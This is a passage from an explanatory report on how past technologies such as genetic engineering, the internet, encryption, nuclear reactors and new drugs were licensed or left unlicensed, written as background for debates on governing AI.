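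The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biological research, turned the restrictions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required tighter containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few. Some experiments needed approval in advance, so the guidelines worked much like a licensing system for anyone with NIH funding. They did not bind private companies, although many followed them voluntarily.

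As genetically engineered products approached the market, the White House decided against a new law. Its 1986 *Coordinated Framework* told agencies to judge each product by its characteristics and intended use, under existing laws on drugs, food, pesticides and plant pests. Officials thought genetic engineering created no new kind of risk, and they did not want to hold back an industry in which America led. A drug made by engineered bacteria therefore needed the same approval as any other drug. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has mostly relied on developers of food from engineered crops to consult it voluntarily.

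The European Community took the opposite approach in 1990. Under its directive, and the one that replaced it in 2001, anyone releasing or selling a genetically modified organism needs consent first, whatever the organism is for. The law exempts older methods, such as irradiating seeds to cause random mutations. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption did not cover newer gene-editing methods, so a plant with one precise edit needed authorisation even though an irradiated plant with many random mutations did not.

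Critics of the European system point to its delays. The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed applications. Supporters reply that requiring approval lets the public refuse a product before it spreads, and that ecological harm can be hard to reverse.

The American choice also leaves gaps, because it relies on laws written for other purposes. The Department of Agriculture based its control of engineered plants on its power over plant pests. When the lawn-care company Scotts developed a herbicide-tolerant grass without using any DNA from a pest, the department concluded in 2011 that it could not regulate the plant. Whether a developer needed permission therefore depended on how the plant was engineered, which the policy was supposed to ignore.

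Professional restraint has also weakened since Asilomar. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, although scientists had called for a moratorium on such work. He had broken Chinese regulations and later received a three-year prison sentence, but other researchers had known of the project and did not stop it. Vermeer attributes the success of the first moratorium to a small community that agreed about the risks and argued mainly over technical safety. Editing embryos involved more people, more money and ethical questions they could not agree on.

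### The internet and software

The US government paid for much of the early internet but never required a licence to connect a computer, publish a web page or release a program. Engineers settled technical standards through open documents called Requests for Comments, and the National Science Foundation handed its main network over to private operators in 1995. In 1997 the Clinton administration made this restraint official policy in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which held that the private sector should lead and that any rules should be minimal and predictable. The EU went further in a 2000 directive that forbids member states to require prior authorisation simply for providing an online service. Online banks and pharmacies still needed the same licences as other banks and pharmacies.

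Several reasons supported this decision. The early internet posed no obvious danger to life, and governments hoped it would create a large new industry. Publishing online is also speech, and the US Supreme Court gave it full constitutional protection in 1997. Controlling millions of users and programmers one by one would have been hard but possible, as China has required commercial websites to hold licences since 2000.

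Vermeer thinks the early internet may be a best case for private-sector leadership, but he also describes what governments gave up. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, once refused an American request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier, arguing that this would weaken security. A different design for the system that translates website names into addresses might also have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments.

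He connects this to the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can foresee the harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, changing it is expensive. He does not claim that more government control would have been better, since officials might have made different mistakes.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s mostly governments used it, but then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research. For about two decades, US law classed encryption products as munitions, and exporters of strong ones needed official approval.

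In practice, officials usually allowed exports only if the encryption was weak or the authorities could obtain a copy of the key. For much of the 1990s, ordinary software was easy to export only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible combinations. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found such a key in three and a half hours using 250 computers at once. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many combinations.

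The controls on encryption lost support as banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on it. In 1996 the National Research Council, part of the national academies, concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks. American software firms complained that foreign rivals faced no such limits. Courts also began to consider whether publishing computer code was speech, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing his encryption code. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, before any final ruling.

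Vermeer believes the controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption. However, determined users still got it, and they may have been the people who worried the NSA most. The controls also slowed its adoption inside the United States and left weak "export-grade" options in technical standards. As late as 2023, researchers found security flaws linked to this practice in a radio standard that public safety organisations use. The policy's benefits are harder to assess, because whatever intelligence the NSA gained from weaker encryption abroad is mostly secret. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any AI plan that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

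### How the RAND study sorts its cases

Vermeer compares encryption, genetic engineering and the internet with nuclear technology on four characteristics. He chose these technologies partly because influential people had already proposed them as models for governing AI.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
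| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Two entries in Vermeer's table depend on what he chose to count. He classes the internet as safe because its dangers were not apparent at the start, and he lists no military use for genetic engineering because he considers the field as it stood around the time of Asilomar and leaves out biological weapons.

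He then matches the cases to possible kinds of AI. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor, he suggests borrowing from nuclear governance. Low-risk AI could be governed like the internet. The approach taken to genetic engineering, which relies on researchers agreeing about the risks, might suit AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. He considers such agreement essential in every case, and notes that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call to pause AI development.

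Vermeer studies governance in general, including treaties and professional norms, so his table cannot show whether licensing would have worked better. Steam and electricity also suggest that the need for a licence doesn't depend only on whether there is something physical to control. Boilers and lamps are both physical, but Congress licensed passenger steamboats because a single failure could kill many passengers and an inspector could test the boiler beforehand.

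Frontier AI has something in common with both nuclear technology and encryption. Training a model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a government can count, but the finished weights are a file that anyone with a copy can pass on.

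## How does nuclear licensing work, and what has it cost and prevented?

An American company that wants to run a nuclear reactor needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, for the site, the plant and the fuel. The NRC also licenses each control room operator individually. Some proposals for licensing AI take the NRC as a model.

### One reactor's route to a licence

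TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, is building a reactor called Kemmerer 1 next to a retiring coal plant in Wyoming. The reactor is cooled by liquid sodium instead of water and should produce 345 megawatts. TerraPower spent years talking to NRC staff before filing a 14,000-page application in March 2024, according to Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026).

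The company first needed a construction permit, which requires applicants to submit a preliminary safety analysis and a report on environmental effects. NRC engineers question the applicant about both, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, gives its own opinion. POWER Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the staff finished the technical review in less than 18 months, nine months faster than planned, and that the commissioners voted unanimously for the permit on 4 March 2026.

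The permit lets TerraPower build the plant but not run it, and the commissioners stressed that they had not approved the design. TerraPower expects to finish building by February 2031. Before starting the reactor, TerraPower must submit a final safety analysis of the plant as built, and the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will operate safely. An operating licence lasts 40 years, and the owner can apply to renew it.

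The law requires a public hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. Opponents can also ask for a contested hearing before a board of judges, usually a lawyer and two technical experts. To get one, they have to show that the plant could affect them and identify a specific fault in the application. Once a plant is running, the NRC's resident inspectors work from offices there, walk through the plant daily and can enter any part of it without notice.

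Under this two-step procedure, an owner can spend billions on a plant before learning whether the plant may operate. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost roughly $6bn, but the county and the state refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant closed in 1989 without selling power commercially. That year the NRC introduced a second route. It can certify a manufacturer's standard design once for use at many sites, approve a utility's site in advance, and then issue a combined licence for both construction and operation. During construction the NRC checks only that the plant matches what it approved.

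The Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors in Georgia took this route. The NRC issued the combined licence in February 2012, nearly four years after the application, and unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023. The combined licence removed the risk of a late refusal, but it committed the builder to a detailed design before anyone had tried to build it in the United States. Many later changes needed a licence amendment. TerraPower and the two other developers that won permits in 2026 went back to the two-step route, which suits a new design because it leaves the details until later.

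### How the NRC judges safety

The oldest method is to imagine particular accidents and require the plant to survive them. One of these design-basis accidents is a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. The applicant must show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below about 1,200°C even if one important piece of safety equipment also failed.

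Because a list of accidents may be incomplete, regulators also require defence in depth, which means several independent barriers. In a conventional reactor, the fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material. Metal tubes surround the pellets, a steel vessel and its pipes contain the tubes, and a thick containment building encloses all of this. Emergency plans for the surrounding area are the last layer. The layers can vary with the design. The Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor planned for a chemical works in Texas, encloses each fuel particle in its own heat-resistant coating. Its developer expects this to support an emergency zone of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for conventional reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

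Neither method shows a regulator how likely a serious accident is. Probabilistic risk assessment is meant to calculate this by listing the ways a plant can fail and estimating the chance of each. One of its tools is the fault tree, which starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

Suppose that a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years on average. Either of two pumps can then supply enough emergency water, and each pump fails to start one time in 100. But both pumps draw their water through the same valve, which sticks shut one time in 1,000. Emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks:

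- chance that both pumps fail: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000
- chance that cooling fails: 1/10,000 + 1/1,000 = about 11/10,000
- yearly chance of core damage from this cause: 1/1,000 × 11/10,000 = about 1.1 in a million

A third pump would lower the total risk by only about 9%, because the valve causes most of it. An analyst who overlooked the valve would underestimate the risk by a factor of 11. Real plants have had similar faults. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables, which disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling at once. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

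The first full assessment was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. It estimated that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of operating a reactor. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

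The NRC now aims for less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down in major accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the NRC's goal. However, the three at Fukushima had a common cause, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed. Five meltdowns are also too few to tell us much about the safety of the reactors running today.

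### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the government's nuclear programme, including its weapons. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe.

The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC's advisory committee on safety doubted that there was enough evidence to approve Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor planned near Detroit. The AEC withheld the committee's letter from the public and issued a construction permit. Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC because the agency could still refuse an operating licence. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that refusal becomes much harder after an owner has spent millions on a plant, an objection that still applies to any licence issued in stages.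 Fermi 1 started up, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, though very little radioactive material escaped.

The AEC lost more of its credibility in the early 1970s. Small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheated core. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, several of the AEC's own experts testified that its cooling rules were inadequate, and critics accused it of keeping such doubts quiet. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving regulation to the new NRC, and research and promotion to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

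The split did not change attitudes immediately, since most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found in 1979 that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced regulation.

### The liability cap

Private insurers in the 1950s would not cover the worst accident a reactor could have, and utilities would not build reactors without cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which works alongside licensing. A plant's owner must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, currently $500m per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $166m per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16bn. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether taxpayers should pay the rest. In a serious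 accident, operators also give up many of their usual legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

The Japanese government expects the Fukushima accident to cost more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100bn, so the liability cap could leave the public or the victims with most of the cost of such a disaster. The cap also makes liability a weaker deterrent, which, on Shavell's analysis, is a reason to rely more on licensing.

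A liability cap is also a subsidy, because owners avoid buying insurance for damage above it. The economists Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes estimated the subsidy in 1998 at about $2m per reactor per year. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. Both estimates depend on how likely a very large accident is, which nobody knows well. Owners also have a reason to watch their competitors' safety, because each must help pay for any other owner's accident. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect its members' plants.

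### Deaths and near misses

Hannah Ritchie produced the most widely used comparison of energy sources for the website Our World in Data by combining several studies of deaths from accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour is about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Biomass | 4.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
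| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The figures for fossil fuels come mostly from a 2007 study of European air pollution by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, and they would differ elsewhere. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but it counts only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. One of the highest published estimates, in a report for a Green member of the European Parliament, is that Chernobyl will eventually cause up to 60,000 cancer deaths. Dividing that number by the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have produced raises the nuclear figure to about 0.6, still well below the figure for gas.

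The table covers reactors in many countries, so it doesn't show how much licensing contributed. Comparing Three Mile Island with Chernobyl gives a better clue. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment building that regulators had required held almost all of the radioactive material. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received a smaller dose, on average, than a chest X-ray gives. The Chernobyl reactor had no such building. It also had a less stable design, and the Soviet state both built and supervised it, so containment explains only part of the difference in harm.

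Licensing has also come close to failing. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving less than a centimetre of metal lining to hold the pressure. NRC staff had wanted an earlier shutdown to inspect for cracks, but the agency let the owner wait. Its inspector general later concluded that the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

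Fewer reactors can also mean more deaths from coal. Germany shut down 10 of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how the country's power plants would have run without the closures. They found that coal replaced much of the lost power and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Germany closed reactors it had already licensed, but a licensing system that discourages new reactors can have the same effect where coal is the alternative.

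### Why American reactors became so expensive

Utilities finished around 50 reactors after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, almost all with permits from before it. The NRC issued no permit to build a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. From 2012 it issued combined licences for 14 reactors, and utilities have completed only two of them, Vogtle 3 and 4. Utilities abandoned two more in South Carolina in 2017 after spending about $9bn, and the owners of the other ten never started construction.

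Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, studied 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 and found that the cost per unit of capacity rose by 142% after adjusting for inflation. He argued that as the number of plants grew, regulators tightened the rules for each one to keep the total risk from growing. The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed the regulators more harshly in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). During the 1970s, the steel needed per unit of output rose by 41% and the length of piping by 50%, and builders often had to tear out finished work to meet new rules. Cohen believed that this "regulatory ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of a plant.

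Later work attributes a smaller share of the cost increase to regulation. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down American costs item by item and attributed at least 30% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to safety rules. More than half of the increase came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision. These two shares overlap, because stricter rules require more engineers and supervisors. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. The study also found that workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had assumed.

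*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction, of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs nearly tripled among American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot have caused that increase. South Korea's costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008, while one state-owned company repeatedly built similar designs. Licensing therefore doesn't make rising costs inevitable. Other researchers replied that excluding interest hides the cost of delays, and that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures. In 2012 it emerged that Korean suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

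Slower growth in demand mattered too. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year before 1973 and by less than half that afterwards. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, including those ordered before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and high interest rates made reactors still under construction much more expensive. Problems after licensing can also raise costs. The two reactors at Vogtle were meant to cost about $14bn but cost more than $30bn, after their builders started work with an incomplete design, parts arrived late or faulty, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. The NRC contributed to the overrun by requiring new designs to withstand the crash of a large airliner, which meant redesigning the outer building.

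### Overcaution or earned safety?

People who think the NRC is overcautious point out that nuclear power is one of the safest sources of electricity, yet faces far stricter regulation than coal plants, which kill many more people. Their main example is the NRC's treatment of low doses of radiation. Regulators assume that every dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. They have therefore required plants to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. NRC chairman Ho Nieh wants to drop this requirement but keep the limits. In Federal News Network's *NRC seeks 'clarity' in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), he compares the requirement to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit to go as slowly as they reasonably can.

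The opposing view is that nuclear power is safe because regulators were strict. Many expensive rules followed failures, including fire protection rules after Browns Ferry and requirements for better control rooms and training after Three Mile Island. A serious accident can also make a region uninhabitable for years without killing many people, so deaths per terawatt-hour leave out much of the harm. About 150,000 people left their homes after Fukushima.

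These views are largely compatible. Containment buildings and independent backup systems clearly reduce the harm from accidents, and the evidence for them is much stronger than the evidence for cutting radiation doses that are already tiny. But the cost studies rarely separate the two kinds of rule, so the overall cost of regulation is little help in deciding which rules a country could safely drop.

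### The reforms since 2024

Both parties in Congress came to think licensing was too slow. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut the fees for reviewing advanced reactors, gave the NRC new powers to hire staff and pay them more, and told it to avoid unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear power. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and deadlines of at most 18 months for decisions on new reactors.

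The NRC finalised the first major change to its reactor rules under that order on 22 October 2026. Companies that have tested a reactor in a Department of Energy or Department of War programme can now use the results when they apply for a commercial licence. The final rule still requires them to show how the earlier approval meets NRC requirements, and to account for any changes in the design, the site or the hazards. The executive order goes further, stating that the NRC should look only at new risks, not those the other departments have already addressed.

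FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that supporters such as the Heritage Foundation called the traditional process slow and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists and others worried that classified data and different safety thresholds could weaken independent civilian oversight. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so the rule brings back some of the overlap between promotion and regulation that Congress tried to end in 1974. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and it added wording to confirm that safety standards had not changed.

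A second final rule speeds up contested hearings and applies to those announced from 3 December 2026. It sorts cases into three tracks:

- standard, for most new reactors, with an 18-month schedule;
- focused, for simpler cases such as licence renewals, with a 12-month schedule;
- expedited, for the narrowest cases, such as small increases in a plant's power, with a six-month schedule.

The NRC expects standard and focused hearings to take about 11 to 13.5 months and expedited ones less than six, according to the National Law Review (2026). Judges will no longer wait for the staff to finish the technical review before starting a hearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The NRC dropped a proposed limit on representation by non-lawyers that would have made it harder for local groups to take part.

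The general overhaul was still a proposal in late autumn 2026. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page package of 17 measures from July, with a final version due around the end of the year or early 2027. Another broad proposal, issued on 11 September, covers existing plants as well as new applicants. The NRC also proposed in July to leave effects such as noise, dust and water quality out of its main environmental reviews unless it has the power to prevent them. POWER Magazine's *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal* notes that this could give opponents fewer grounds for a challenge.

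Reviews have already become faster. The table measures them from the day the company applied, but the NRC's figures usually start when it accepts the application, a month or two later.

| Reactor | Applied | Decision | Time taken | What the NRC permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | March 2008 | February 2012 | About 46 months | Construction and operation |
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | March 2024 | March 2026 | About 23 months | Construction only |
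| Clinch River, Tennessee | May 2025 | September 2026 | About 16 months | Construction only |
| Long Mott, Texas | March 2025 | November 2026 | About 19 months | Construction only |

Vogtle's review took longest partly because it also covered operation, so it isn't a fair comparison with the others. Clinch River also had a head start because the NRC had approved its site in 2019 (Newsroom America, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). All three recent projects still need an operating licence. Even with a permit, Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, has not yet decided whether to build it. The NRC granted all three permits before the general overhaul was final, which suggests that much of the delay came from how the agency and applicants worked rather than from what the regulations required.

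The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, attributes most of the loss to voluntary retirements. The NRC had barely used its new powers under the ADVANCE Act, paying $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff and replacing them with "interns and fellows".

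Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the size of the NRC's staff matters less than its methods, because the agency had about 4,000 employees in 2010 and was still slow. It adds that most of the people the auditors interviewed were not worried about safety or timely reviews. But the auditors thought it was too soon to judge whether the new methods make up for the lost staff. The NRC also has much of the hardest work left to do after it issues the early permits, since it must examine the finished designs and the plants themselves before the plants can operate.

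Some critics worry more about the NRC's independence than about numbers. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and the White House now reviews the NRC's major rules before publication. In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The AEC withheld this committee's warning about Fermi 1 in 1956.

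## How are drugs and aircraft approved, and what has approval achieved?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides on only a handful of new reactors, so its record provides little evidence of how often approval decisions are right. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves around 50 new drugs a year, and airliners approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make millions of flights, so economists, doctors and accident investigators have had far more evidence to study.

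### From honest labels to proof of effect

The first American drug law, in 1906, dealt mainly with purity and labelling. A company could put a medicine on sale without telling anyone, and the government had to prove that the label was false before it could remove the product. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) recounts that the Supreme Court decided the law did not cover false claims that a medicine worked. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where the seller intended to defraud. When a former shirt salesman called Lee Barlett sold an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes, the government brought his customers' death certificates to court, but the jury sided with him.

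In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company started selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether the solvent was poisonous. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and it killed 107 people, many of them children. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, Massengill had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing ethanol.

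A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933 and passed the year after the poisonings. From 1938 a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180. The 1938 system was therefore closer to notification than to licensing.

Thalidomide ended the system under which a new drug was approved if the FDA didn't object. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept this German sleeping pill off the American market by repeatedly asking its distributor for more data. In Western Europe, it caused thousands of babies to be born with malformed limbs. The distributor had given it to American doctors as an experimental drug, under very loose rules, and *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States.

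In October 1962 Congress extended drug law beyond safety, requiring companies to show through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug did what they claimed. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive new drugs that did little good, and he won enough votes after the thalidomide disaster. The FDA now had to approve each drug expressly, and an application no longer took effect automatically when a deadline passed. The agency also gained power over human trials, whose participants had to give informed consent.

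The thalidomide scandal led to a rule about effectiveness, even though the scandal was about safety and the existing law had stopped the drug. The rule makes sense because regulators can hardly judge safety and effectiveness separately. Chemotherapy, for example, is poisonous and is acceptable only because it treats cancer.

### One painkiller's route to the pharmacy

Suzetrigine, a painkiller from the American company Vertex, blocks a channel that nerves use to send pain signals. After testing a drug like this in cells and animals, a company files its plans for human trials with the FDA. The company may begin the trials after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but an ethics board at the hospital or research institute must also agree.

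In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to look for side effects and a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works. In its phase 2 trials, Vertex gave suzetrigine or a comparison treatment to 303 people who had just had a tummy tuck and 274 who had had bunion surgery, and the highest dose relieved pain better than a placebo over 48 hours.

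Phase 3 repeats the test on a larger scale. About 2,200 patients having the same two operations were randomly assigned suzetrigine, a placebo or a standard opioid combination, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Suzetrigine beat the placebo in both trials but did not beat the opioid, which the law did not require it to do.

The FDA accepted Vertex's application in July 2024 and approved the drug on 30 January 2025 for moderate to severe short-term pain in adults. Doctors can prescribe it for other uses, but Vertex generally cannot advertise those uses.

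Suzetrigine moved quickly compared with the usual times in the table, which come from an industry study covering 2011 to 2020. The table's success rates are more recent and come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which uses data from the company Citeline on 10,954 programmes, each of which is one drug tested for one disease.

| Stage | Main question | Average time | Share that moves on |
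|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | Does it beat a placebo or existing treatment? | 3.3 years | 55.0% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 91.8% |

Of every 1,000 drug programmes that enter phase 1, about 73 reach the FDA and 67 win approval, so the final review stops only about six. Companies know what evidence they need and rarely apply without it, so the evidence requirement has most of its effect before any official reads an application. Firms also drop programmes when a rival is ahead or the market looks too small, so some of the 927 that never reach the FDA involve good drugs.

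The overall success rate of 6.7% is down from 10.4% in a 2014 study. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, think the usual method of multiplying the success rates of each phase is biased. They compared the number of drugs that 18 large companies started testing with the number that won a first approval, and got an average success rate of about 14%.

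Even a large trial can miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one such case. Companies must therefore report problems after approval, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The FDA usually responds by adding a warning to the label. Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological products approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that 32% later had a serious new safety warning or, in three cases, a withdrawal from the market.

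Monitoring can also be slow. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

The best-known attempt to add up the costs of drug approval is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). It begins with a fall in the number of new chemical compounds that companies introduced as medicines, from an average of 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

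To estimate how much of this the law had caused, he fitted a formula to data from 1948 to 1962. It used prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already available to predict the number of new drugs. The formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

He then estimated what the missing drugs were worth to patients, using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. He derived a demand curve by comparing the prices and market shares of new drugs across types of medicine. By this estimate, the drugs introduced in a single year were worth $51.9m a year to patients before the law and $9.9m a year after it.

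Peltzman then subtracted from this loss the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if useless drugs had been common, doctors and patients would have learned that they didn't work and stopped buying them. But new drugs introduced in 1960–62 had an average market share of 8.3% after one year and still had 8.3% after four. He estimated the waste in the first year at just $0.4m. After adding up the benefits over the life of the drugs, he estimated a net loss of $330m to $400m a year, about the same as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

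Peltzman checked this against expert opinion. California and Illinois listed the drugs they would pay for on behalf of poor patients, and drugs introduced after 1962 were no more likely to be listed than earlier ones. Evidence from the American Medical Association was more favorable to the law. Its reviewers doubted 16 of the 80 drugs they covered from 1960–62, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. But Peltzman calculated that waste had fallen only about as much as the total value of new drugs had. In his view, an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done much the same.

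Seidman, a political scientist, wrote in 1977 that such studies had met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers. Economists also argued about Peltzman's paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, starting with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the same journal. Peltzman's paper has several weaknesses.

Peltzman left out safety, as he acknowledges, so his estimate excludes any poisonings the law prevented. His formula also relied on 15 years of data and treated every change after 1962 as an effect of the law. He supported it with a comparison to Britain, where companies introduced slightly fewer new drugs than in America in 1960–61 but about twice as many in 1966–71. But later economists who used Britain as a control found that drug research had become less productive there too, though by less, so the law probably explains only part of the American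 decline.

The assumption that buyers learn which drugs work is harder to defend. Most headaches and infections go away on their own, and patients often credit a useless pill for the recovery, which is why trials need placebos. Panels from the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962 and found many that did not work. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although some had sold for decades.

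That is hard to reconcile with trivial waste, but Peltzman mostly counted different products. Before 1962, new combinations and copies of existing drugs outnumbered new compounds by about seven to one. His data on them gave contradictory results, so he assumed they brought buyers no net benefit and left them out. He also noted that the American Medical Association was very critical of combinations. Much of the waste that the law prevented probably came from these combinations and copies.

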